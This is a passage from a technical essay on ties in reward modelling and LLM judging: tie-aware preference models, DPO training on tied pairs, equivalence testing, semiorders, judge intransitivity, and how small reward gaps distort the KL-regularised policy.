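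It is unclear how much, if at all, a good Ties score improves a trained model. Malik and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with how well each picked the best of 16 responses on other tests. Ties was a weaker predictor than most subsets. They reasonably explain that none of those tests called for the skill that Ties measures.

All these models date from 2025, and newer results are scarce. *Open Rubric System* (2026) lists the same 72.9 and 81.2 for the two 8B Skywork models. Several other evaluations from 2026 leave Ties out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops it because it doesn't fit the evaluation setting, and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) because Ties uses a different protocol. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) omits it because its method needs a single best response, although questions with several right answers would seem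 useful for its test of whether reward models' confidence matches their accuracy.

### Ties that come from a coarse scale

LLM judges that rate responses from 1 to 10 often give equal scores, but this is weak evidence of equal quality. Malik and colleagues found that such judges tend to give several candidates for a prompt the same rating. In *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for scoring research ideas, judges restricted to whole numbers often gave exact ties in 40–60% of comparisons or more. Reward models with decimal scores tied far less often, and the paper's own reward models tied in about 1% of cases or fewer.

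A judge can reach tie rates this high without any insight into quality. If it gave each idea a 7 or an 8 by tossing a coin, it would tie about half of all pairs. A tie rate doesn't show whether the judge tied the responses it should have. The Ties subset gives better evidence because it also checks the wrong answers.

### What a second response adds

Another way to group responses is by what a user would gain from having both. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to measure how varied language models' answers are. It counts two responses as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, and as functionally equivalent otherwise. Its example is a pair of stories with the same plot and different character names. The stories contain different statements, but someone who has read the first gains little from the second.

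This differs both from having the same meaning and from being equally good:

| Pair of responses | Same meaning? | Functionally equivalent? | Equally good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" and "Red is one of them" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Red" and "Green" | no | no, for someone who wants alternatives | yes |
| Two equally well-told stories with one plot and different names | no | yes | yes |
| The bare and rambling paracetamol answers | only by a loose test | yes | not in usefulness |

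The second and fourth rows matter most for rewards. "Red" and "green" deserve the same reward even though a second colour adds something, so a class of functionally equivalent responses can be too small to serve as a class of equal reward. It can also be too mixed, because the rambling answer adds nothing useful to the bare one but makes the reader work harder for the same figure.

The order of reading also matters, so the definition is safe only if it counts a benefit in either order as a difference. The full paracetamol answer gives a warning to someone who has read only the bare one, but the bare answer adds nothing to the full one. Order matters even more when one answer is wrong. Someone who has read "4,000 mg" gains nothing from "8,000 mg", but someone who read "8,000 mg" first could avoid an overdose by then reading the right figure.

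Zhang and colleagues annotated 1,100 pairs of responses for functional equivalence. They used 1,000 pairs to train a DeBERTa model to recognise equivalent responses and the other 100 to test it. Its accuracy was 79%, and its F1 score, which balances missed matches against false ones, was 0.811. With only 100 test pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 86%.

To form classes, the method compares each new response with a randomly chosen member of each existing class and adds it to the first class that matches. Errors accumulate as they do in the greedy clustering of meanings. Suppose ten responses are all equivalent, and the classifier independently recognises each equivalent pair 79% of the time. The chance that all ten end up in one class is $0.79^9$, or about 12%. Such errors are tolerable when averaging over many prompts, but much less so when each response's reward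 depends on its class.

NoveltyBench itself scores quality separately. A reward model gives each response a quality $u_i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and the value of a sequence of $k$ responses is

$$\mathrm{utility}_k = \frac{n_1u_1 + p\,n_2u_2 + p^2n_3u_3 + \dots + p^{k-1}n_ku_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}},$$

where $n_i$ is 1 if response $i$ starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The constant $p=0.8$ is the chance that the user asks for another response after each one. Take three responses with qualities 8, 8 and 6. If all three are different, the utility is $(8+6.4+3.84)/2.44 \approx 7.5$. If the second is equivalent to the first, it contributes nothing and the utility falls to about 4.9.

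The second response is just as good as before, and would have counted in full had it come first. Its value here depends on the responses around it, whereas a reward equivalence class concerns what each response deserves as an answer to the prompt. (Training methods can reward variety deliberately, but that is an additional aim.)

The results also show that a model can produce more distinct responses than another and still have lower utility. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 distinct responses out of ten per prompt, the most of the 20 models tested, but its utility was only 2.81. Gemma 2 2B averaged 5.66 and had the highest utility, 4.63. GPT-4o averaged 2.88, with a utility of 3.27.

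### Scoring responses that people rate alike

Right answers to the rainbow question are easy to list, but nobody can list all the good metaphors about time. For such prompts, human ratings have to show which responses are equally good. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected an unusually large number of ratings per response. (The paper's separate claim that models converge on the same ideas is the one whose similarity threshold Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined.)

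They took 50 open-ended prompts, chose 15 responses to each and had 25 people rate every response from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. They also collected 25 judgements on each of 10 pairs of responses per prompt, 12,500 in all, recording which response people preferred and how strongly. They then compared the average human rating with scores from six leading reward models, four LLM judges and 56 language models. The language models' scores were based on the probability each model assigned to the response.

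The average ratings were often similar even when individuals preferred different responses. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that several responses can be equally good, and they object that current reward models give such responses different scores. To test this, they measured the correlation between model and human scores on all the responses, then on subsets with similar human ratings and subsets on which annotators disagreed. The correlation was lower on both kinds of subset for all three kinds of scorer.

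The correlation falls on similar responses partly because their ratings span a narrower range. Jiang and colleagues selected these responses by removing those with unusually high or low ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, their strictest filter would keep the middle 82% and cut the standard deviation by about a third. A scorer with a correlation of 0.80 on the full set would then fall to about 0.68, even if its errors were as large as before. Correlation is also the wrong goal if the remaining responses really are equally good, because there is no true order to match. It would be more useful to measure how widely the model's scores vary among responses that people rate alike, as the Ties test does.

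The averages also become less reliable when people disagree. If 25 ratings are split evenly between 1 and 5, the standard error of their average is about 0.4 points, compared with 0.1 if they are split evenly between 3 and 4. Some of the poorer fit on disputed responses may therefore be due to noise in the human averages.

### Agreed ties and opposed preferences

As the example of the liver warning showed, an even split can come from shared indifference or from opposed preferences. Only shared indifference makes a tie that everyone accepts. To find pairs with high disagreement, Jiang and colleagues use

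$$P_{\text{disagree}} = 1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + 0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ count the annotators who prefer each response and $C_{\text{tie}}$ counts those who see a tie. The table works this out for three invented sets of votes, along with their entropy.

| Votes | Prefer first | Tie | Prefer second | $P_{\text{disagree}}$ | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
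| Agreed tie | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Opposed preferences | 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Clear winner | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The formula gives a unanimous tie the same value as an even split, so the "high disagreement" pairs could include some on which everybody agreed. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with other ways of choosing the pairs, so this doesn't overturn their result, but it shows how easily the two are confused. Entropy, which they used for the ratings of single responses, does separate them, but it ignores how far apart the ratings are. Ratings split evenly between 3 and 4 have the same entropy as ratings split evenly between 1 and 5.

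Annotators often have opposing preferences. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, analysed two datasets with repeated human judgements. In MultiPref, where people compared pairs of responses, 45.64% of the pairs had at least one annotator on each side. In HelpSteer2, where they rated single responses from 0 to 4, 24.34% of the responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

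The first figure overstates how often people are deeply divided, because one careless annotator can create an opposing vote. If four annotators each chose the wrong side 10% of the time, 34% of pairs would have votes on both sides even if every pair had a clear winner. Wang and colleagues classed only 11.40% of the MultiPref pairs as polarized. On harmlessness, annotators agreed completely on 87.11% of the examples. In many of these, they probably agreed that the responses were tied, since neither response to an ordinary question is likely to be harmful.

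Raters can also disagree about facts, not just taste. HelpSteer2 annotators were almost as divided over correctness (24.24% of responses had both low and high ratings) as over helpfulness. If half the raters accept 8,000 mg of paracetamol and half reject it, someone should check the dose rather than average the ratings, which would make a dangerous answer look mediocre.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each response, so that it can represent divided opinion. The model detects disagreement only weakly. On helpfulness, its scores formed separate groups for 63.2% of the responses with both low and high human ratings, but also for 37.6% of those whose ratings were at most one point apart. At these rates, only about 53% of the responses with separate groups of scores would have human ratings two or more points apart, compared with 43% of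 all responses.

Even with perfect information about the ratings, someone has to decide how to turn them into a reward. Suppose one response gets ratings of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another gets 0, 0, 4 and 4. Both average 2, so a reward based on the average puts them in the same class. Wang and colleagues also tested a more cautious score, the average minus 0.4 times the standard deviation, which would give the first response 2 and the second 1.2. Choosing the best response by this score improved results in every setting they tested, though always by less than 0.4 percentage points.

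Which rule is better depends on why the raters disagree. If the second response is a joke that half of them find hilarious, the cautious score would rank a bland joke that nobody minds above it. If it is medical advice and the low ratings come from people who noticed a dangerous omission, even 1.2 is too high.

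## How can a tie in quality be measured?

Raters can show that two responses are equally good without anyone comparing what the responses mean. If raters repeatedly say that neither "red" nor "green" is the better answer to the rainbow question, this is direct evidence that both deserve the same reward. The Bradley-Terry formula can't use this evidence because it requires one response to win. A rater who sees no difference still has to choose one, and that choice looks like a preference.

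### Giving ties a probability

Two older statistical models add a tie as a third outcome. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that raters can't perceive very small differences, so a rater declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold $\alpha$. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of two responses and $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, the probabilities are

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + \nu e^{r_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}{(e^{r_1}+\nu e^{r_2})(e^{r_2}+\nu e^{r_1})}.$$

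Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of a win and a loss. With $\eta$ for the tendency to declare ties, this gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+2\eta\sqrt{e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\eta\sqrt{e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+2\eta\sqrt{e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}}.$$

Suppose "red" and "green" both have a reward of 0, so that every exponential equals 1. Under the Rao-Kupper model with $\nu = 2$, each response wins with probability $1/(1+2) = 1/3$, and they tie with probability $3/(3 \times 3) = 1/3$. Under Davidson's model with $\eta = 0.5$, the denominator is $1+1+1$, so each outcome again has probability $1/3$. The table shows how the probabilities change as the first response gets better.

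| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| 1 | 57.6%, 26.9%, 15.5% | 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% |
| 3 | 90.9%, 6.6%, 2.4% | 78.6%, 17.5%, 3.9% |

Davidson's model gives the same odds of a win against a loss as Bradley-Terry, about 2.7 to 1 for a gap of 1. In the Rao-Kupper model the odds are 3.7 to 1 for the same gap, because the threshold turns a larger share of losses than of wins into ties.

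Davidson's version also makes it easy to estimate the reward gap from votes. If 100 raters give the first response 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses, the estimated gap is $\ln(45/25) \approx 0.59$. If wins and losses are equal, the estimated gap is zero, however many ties there are.

The number of ties depends on the raters and their instructions as well as on the responses. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that equally good responses tie half the time, which means setting $\nu = 3$ and $\eta = 1$. Using the same parameter value for all pairs also can't distinguish pairs that raters agree are tied from pairs on which raters are evenly split, since the estimated gap in quality is zero for both.

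### Training on tied pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses by widening the gap between their implicit rewards, without a separate reward model. Developers usually leave ties out of the training data. Chen and colleagues note that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar responses and the Qwen2 team paired only the responses its reward model scored highest and lowest.

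To test whether ties are worth keeping, Chen and colleagues had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They also trained a model to summarise posts, treating about 15% of the summary pairs as tied because an earlier DPO model barely distinguished the two.

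Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the models worse at both tasks but kept them closer to the reference model. Replacing Bradley-Terry with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model and labelling the ties as ties avoided this drop in performance and still kept the models closer to the reference.

Labeling a pair as a tie changes how training adjusts the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. Suppose one response in a tied pair has an implicit reward 1 higher than the other. If that response is labeled the winner, ordinary DPO widens the gap with a weight of 0.27. If the pair is labeled a tie, the Rao-Kupper version with $\nu = 3$ narrows the gap with a weight of 0.37. When the gap is zero, ordinary DPO pushes the responses apart with a weight of 0.5, while the Rao-Kupper version leaves the gap unchanged. Chen and colleagues also note that the ideal policy keeps the reference model's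 odds between two tied responses, as it does for any two responses with equal rewards.

These experiments give better evidence about how to train on ties than about how to find them. An automatic score or an earlier model picked out the tied pairs, and no human rater judged them to be equal.

Ignoring ties can also distort a reward model. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, consider raters who follow the Rao-Kupper model but have to pick a winner, and who choose at random when they see a tie. A reward model that fits Bradley-Terry to these choices learns the gap

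$$\Delta\hat r = \Delta r + \ln\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-\Delta r}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-\Delta r}}$$

when the true gap is $\Delta r$. With $\nu = 3$, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77. A gap of zero stays at zero, so forced choices don't separate equally good responses, but they do make unequal ones look more alike.

Liu and colleagues also found that training with a model of ties gave better results than training without one. Language models labelled the ties in the data, and the researchers call the lack of human-labelled ties the paper's main limitation.

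Their examples also show why a small estimated gap is weak evidence of equality. In one, a person asks for help with a running routine, and the two responses ask what kind of running or program they want. The average gap across ten reward models is 0.0027, which seems right. In another, a person asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One response lists several themes, while the other repeats that the book is about poverty and adds that we want our children to live well. The average gap is 0.0, although many readers would find the list more useful.

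A developer can also reduce the number of ties by asking for finer scores. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used an LLM judge to choose the preference pairs for DPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing a 5-point scale with averages on a 100-point scale raised the trained model's win rate on a standard benchmark from 20.9% to 24.2%, or from 19.1% to 20.5% when corrected for response length. The experiment doesn't show whether breaking ties caused the gain, because the new scores also changed the order of some pairs that weren't tied.

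### "No difference found" and "shown to be equal"

A comparison that finds no clear winner doesn't show that two responses are equal, because it may be too small to detect a difference. In *IdeaReward*, two experts compared research ideas chosen by the paper's reward model with ideas chosen by GPT-5.5 on 60 topics. Leaving out ties, they preferred the reward model's choice 63.3% of the time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If 30 topics had a clear winner, this would mean 19 wins, and the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 78%, a range that includes both equality and a large advantage for the reward model.

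With 30 comparisons, a standard significance test would fail more than four times in five to detect a true win rate of 60%. Anyone who treated "not significant" as "equal" would therefore put many unequal responses in the same class, and the less data they collected, the more often this would happen.

To show that two responses are equally good, a researcher needs an equivalence margin, a range of differences too small to matter. The researcher chooses the margin before seeing the results, then checks whether the data rule out differences outside it. A reasonable margin might be a win rate between 45% and 55%. Under Bradley-Terry, those limits correspond to a reward gap of 0.2 in either direction, so the gap of 0.25 between the two colour-film answers would fall just outside the margin.

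The number of comparisons needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)\,(z_{0.95}+z_{0.90})^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{0.25 \times (1.645+1.282)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 857,$$

where $p$ is the true win rate, here 50%, and $\delta$ is the distance from 50% to the edge of the margin. The value 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of declaring two responses equal when the true rate lies at the edge. The value 1.282 gives an 80% chance of success if the responses really are equal, allowing a 10% chance of failure on each side. So the test takes roughly 860 comparisons, and the first response has to win between 410 and 447 of them.

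The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the margin. A range of 40% to 60% needs only about 210, while 49% to 51% needs more than 21,000. The number also rises if the responses are slightly unequal. If the true rate is 52%, still well inside the original margin, the test needs about 1,700 comparisons. Allowing ties lowers the number, because the results vary less when each tie counts as half a win. If a third of the verdicts are ties, about 570 comparisons are enough.

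Even so, nobody could test every pair of responses this way during training. A GRPO group of 64 has 2,016 pairs, which would require about 1.7 million comparisons for one prompt. Combining many pairs in one test takes fewer comparisons, but it measures the overall win rate rather than whether each pair is equal. If the shorter response wins 90% of the time in half the pairs and 10% in the other half, its overall win rate is 50%, although hardly any of the pairs are equal.

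Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, shows how an equivalence test can give a different result from an ordinary significance test. Xia rewrote 400 medical cases in six styles, such as neutral, polite or anxious, and measured how much the style changed the wording of the models' answers, compared with the variation between repeated runs. The margin was ±0.05 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For the anxious style, the difference was −0.016, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to −0.005. This interval excludes zero, so the style had a detectable effect, but it lies entirely inside the margin, so the effect was too small to count.

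The results for diagnostic accuracy were less conclusive. Every estimated difference was within the margin of 3 percentage points, but five of the confidence intervals extended beyond it. In those cases, the study found no large difference but didn't establish equivalence.

Xia chose the similarity margin because it was about three times the width of the confidence interval for repeated runs. This is a weak justification, because adding cases to the study would shrink the interval without changing how much a given difference matters to a patient. A margin for rewards should likewise depend on the effect of a difference. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, even a reward gap of 0.2 would change the ideal odds between two responses by a factor of about 150.

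### Why tied pairs need not form classes

Even accurately judged ties may not sort responses into groups of equal quality. In 1956 Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If we prepare hundreds of cups ranging from one cube to five, each with slightly more sugar than the last, this person can't tell any cup from the next and is indifferent between them. But they still prefer the first cup to the last, so indifference isn't transitive.

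Luce called the resulting structure a semiorder. Each option $a$ has a value $u(a)$, and a person prefers one option to another only if the difference exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$a \succ b \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(a) > u(b) + \delta.$$

Otherwise the two are tied. The Rao-Kupper model uses a similar threshold but lets the perceived difference vary from one judgement to the next.

The same thing happens if we turn the bare paracetamol answer into the rambling one by adding one irrelevant sentence at a time. Suppose three versions have values of 6.2, 5.6 and 5.0, and raters notice only differences greater than 1. The first version ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first beats the third, so we can't use ties to sort the responses into classes of equal quality.

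More data wouldn't guarantee that two responses equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other. If the first response is better than the second by almost 0.2 in log-odds, and the second is better than the third by the same amount, both pairs are equivalent within the 45–55% margin. But the first is then almost 0.4 better than the third and wins almost 60% of the time. Responses with exactly equal values could be grouped into classes, but no finite number of comparisons can show that two values are exactly equal.

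A semiorder rules out cycles of preference. A judge with a fixed threshold $\delta$ can tie $a$ with $b$ and $b$ with $c$ while preferring $a$ to $c$. But if it prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ is more than $2\delta$ above $c$, so it must also prefer $a$ to $c$. Checking for cycles therefore helps to distinguish a judge with limited precision from one with incoherent preferences.

### Ties from scores and ties from direct comparison

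LLM judges can make hundreds of comparisons cheaply, but many of their ties disappear when the judge is asked a different question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge used only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100. As a result, 67% of the pairs were tied, compared with 16% under the reference scores, which the study treated as correct.

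These ties made the judge much less useful for choosing the best response. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response with the highest score, and breaking ties at random, achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. A judge's scores can therefore distinguish prompts that usually get good responses from those that don't, and still be poor for comparing responses to the same prompt, which is what GRPO requires.

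Landesberg then gave the same judge 7,000 pairs and asked directly which response was better, with a tie as an option. The share of ties fell from 60% to 4%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had been tied although the reference scores differed. The judge picked a winner in 98% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Its accuracy rose from 66% for the smallest gaps in reference scores to 94% for the largest, so the judge could detect differences in many of the pairs that had been tied.

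Direct comparison produced too few ties, whereas separate scores produced too many. The figures imply that about 520 of the pairs tied by the separate scores were also tied in the reference. When the judge compared responses directly, it declared only about 270 ties in all 7,000 pairs, and about 80 of those were in pairs with a real difference. It must therefore have picked a winner in at least 60% of the 520 or so pairs that were tied in the reference.

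The reference scores only approximate quality, as Landesberg acknowledges, so some of the smallest "real" differences may be noise. Direct comparison also worked less well than separate scores when the judges had to compare all four responses with one another under a strict accounting of the tokens used, both for GPT-5 and for a smaller model.

### When a judge's ties contradict one another

*TrustJudge* defines two kinds of inconsistency. One of them, score-comparison inconsistency, occurs when a judge's separate scores for two responses disagree with its direct comparison of them. This includes pairs with equal scores where the direct comparison has a winner, so a coarse scale raises the rate by producing more equal scores. With GPT-4o as the judge on a 5-point scale, the rate was 28%.

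The second kind, a transitivity inconsistency, involves three responses. Wang and colleagues count two patterns:

- **Inequality:** $a$ ties with $b$ and $b$ with $c$, but $a$ and $c$ are not tied.
- **Circular:** $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, but $a$ doesn't beat $c$.

They report the share of sets of four or five responses that contain at least one violation. For sets of five, this share was 15% with Llama 3.1 70B, 24% with GPT-4o and 55% with Llama 3.2 3B. These rates look high partly because a set of five responses contains ten groups of three. If violations were independent, a rate of 15% for sets of five would mean that less than 2% of groups of three had a violation.

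Several later discussions treat ties as the main source of these violations. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) cite *TrustJudge* for the claim that 85–90% of transitivity violations are tie-driven. The original evidence is a chart for two judges from the same family, where the inequality pattern made up 84.6% of the violations for Llama 3.1 8B and 89.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. The figure is accurate for those judges on that dataset, but it isn't a general rate for LLM judges.

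The share of violations that involve a tie could be higher than 90%, because the circular pattern includes cases where $a$ and $c$ are tied. But the researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. Some of the "ties" were therefore cases in which the judge favoured whichever response came first, and it may never have rated the two responses equal.

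Wang and colleagues reduce the violations by adding up the judge's probabilities for each response across both orders. Suppose the judge gives response A a 60% chance of being better when A comes first, and B a 30% chance. When B comes first, the judge gives A 35% and B 50%. The two verdicts differ, so the original method records a tie. The new method chooses A, because A's probabilities add up to 95% and B's to 80%. For sets of five, this lowered the violation rate from 24% to 6% with GPT-4o.

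Fewer contradictions don't necessarily mean better judgements. A judge that always preferred the response that came first alphabetically would have no transitivity violations, but its preferences would have nothing to do with quality. The new method also agreed with the human-checked answers more often, by 1 to 7 percentage points. However, this measure counts a tie as wrong whenever one response is better according to the human-checked answer, so breaking ties can raise the score even if the judge is partly guessing.

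Cycles can also occur when a judge isn't allowed to declare ties. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure them with an old statistic. If response $i$ wins $s_i$ of its comparisons with the other $n-1$ responses, the number of cycles of three is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

If four responses win 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, the formula gives $4 - 2 = 2$ cycles, the maximum for four responses. If three responses are equally good and a judge picks each winner by tossing a coin, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. A cycle may therefore be a sign that the responses are equally good and the judge had no way to declare a tie.

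Pokharel and colleagues also show that verdicts can be free of cycles without measuring quality. A method that puts the responses in a random order and reports every comparison according to that order produces no cycles within a run, but the order is unrelated to quality and changes in the next run. A developer therefore needs to check whether verdicts stay the same across runs as well as whether they are consistent within each run.

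### Contradictions are most common in close pairs

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), Gupta and Kumar compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents and looked for cycles, in which a judge rates A above B, B above C, and C above A. Only 0.8–4.1% of groups of three summaries formed a cycle, but 33–67% of the documents had at least one. They traced most of the cycles to a few documents whose summaries differed only subtly in quality.

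*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4 Turbo, which contradicted itself most often when the three models it was comparing performed similarly. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't follow this pattern. Contradictions can therefore help identify close responses only if the judge is reliable on responses that are far apart in quality. More accurate judges don't always contradict themselves less. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o was less intransitive than Llama 3.1 8B, but asking judges to reason before ranking a pair made them more intransitive even though it made them more accurate.

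Brocai and Becker examined the effect of closeness more directly, using 200 school reading passages and 200 student essays that people had already rated. Six small judges compared pairs of texts in both orders. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of passage pairs and 96% of the farthest quarter.

No judge produced a measurable number of full cycles. Most violations followed the inequality pattern, which affected between 4% and 29% of groups of three, while at most 5% of groups had two wins followed by a tie. This is roughly what semiorders predict. Brocai and Becker accept that such violations can be legitimate. If a judge can't distinguish $a$ from $b$ or $b$ from $c$, but $a$ and $c$ differ enough for it to tell them apart, all three verdicts may be reasonable.

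They argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of the passage pairs, but its final ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human one. GPT-5.4 nano was consistent on 78%, and its correlation was 0.69. Across all the judges and both collections, only consistency on the pairs farthest apart clearly predicted a good ranking.

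The judge is least accurate on close pairs. This does little harm to a ranking, since swapping two nearly equal texts barely changes the order of 200. But deciding which responses should share a reward depends on judging those close pairs accurately.

The essay results show how well a reversed verdict identifies equality. People had given both essays the same score in 28% of pairs, scores one point apart in 45%, and scores at least two points apart in 27%. Ministral 3 3B changed its verdict when the order of the essays changed in 35% of the pairs with equal scores, 24% of those one point apart, and 6% of those further apart. About 44% of its reversals were therefore on pairs with equal human scores, 48% on pairs one point apart, and 7% on pairs further apart. A reversal is good evidence that two essays are close in quality but poor evidence that they are equal. The human scale has only six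 points, so some of the pairs with equal scores must also have differed in quality.

### When a judge's tie reflects equal quality

Equal scores on a coarse scale often hide a difference in the probabilities the judge assigns to each score. In an example from *TrustJudge*, a judge rating a blog post assigns a 62% probability to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4. It would normally report 3, but the probability-weighted average is 3.38. Another response might get a 3 with 95% probability and a 2 with 5%, for an average of 2.95. Both responses receive a 3, although the judge rates the first higher on average. If the averages are far apart, or if a direct comparison picks the same winner whichever response is shown first, the scale probably caused the tie.

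Finer scores alone can't identify ties, because they nearly always differ slightly. Wang and colleagues therefore let users declare a tie when two scores are within a chosen tolerance, and recommend keeping it small. The tolerance is useful for the same reason as an equivalence margin, but it applies to a single estimate. Two scores can be within the tolerance by chance, so the judge also needs enough independent comparisons to rule out a larger gap.

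A tie is better evidence of equal quality if the two responses still tie on a finer scale and win equally often in direct comparisons, whichever comes first. The judge must also have shown that it can detect differences as small as the margin allowed for a tie. A developer could test this by adding an irrelevant sentence to some answers about paracetamol, removing the liver warning from others, and having the judge compare each altered answer with its original. If the judge ties these pairs too, its other ties are weak evidence of equal quality.

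The judge must also know enough about the subject. A judge that didn't know the daily limit for paracetamol might rate "4,000 mg" and "8,000 mg" as equally good on any scale, in either order, and however often it compared them. Tests of consistency would not reveal the mistake; only checking the answers against the correct limit would.

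## What happens in training when equal responses get unequal rewards, or unequal ones equal rewards?

If a judge scores two equally good responses only 0.2 apart, training can greatly change how often the model gives each one, because the ideal policy depends on the exponential of the reward.

### How a reward gap changes the odds

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that the best policy under a KL penalty is the one described earlier, with each reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. We write this policy as

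$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r = \beta(\ln \pi^* - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \ln Z)$. If we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[r - \beta \ln \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

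The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Dividing the probabilities of two responses also removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}.$$

With equal rewards the exponential is 1, which is why tied responses keep their reference odds at any $\beta$.

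Suppose a reference model, asked to name a colour of the rainbow, answers "red" 60% of the time and "green" 40%. Both answers should get the same reward, but the reward model scores "green" 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of "green" over "red" rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The weights become 0.6 for "red" and $0.4 \times 7.4 \approx 2.96$ for "green", so the probability of "green" rises to $2.96/3.56$, or about 83%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\beta$.

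| $\beta$ | Factor applied to the odds | "Red" | "Green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.04 | 148 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.001 | about $10^{87}$ | practically never | practically always |

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, published at ICLR 2026, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ would limit the damage from a mistaken reward gap, but training would also suppress bad responses less. With $\beta = 1$, a reward of 0 instead of 1 lowers a wrong answer's odds against a right one by a factor of only 2.7.

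Mode collapse happens when a policy concentrates on one or a few of the good responses it could give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents this, because every response possible under the reference model keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is very weak. In the last row of the table, "red" keeps a probability of about $10^{-87}$, so no user would ever see it.

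GRPO doesn't pursue exactly this optimum. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that its usual way of estimating the penalty gives biased gradients. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO may in effect use the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions in the formula. An exact forward penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ would take "green" to 76% instead of 83%, and equal rewards would still preserve the original odds. The size of the distortion therefore depends on the implementation, but training magnifies a mistaken reward gap under either penalty.

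### How GRPO enlarges small gaps

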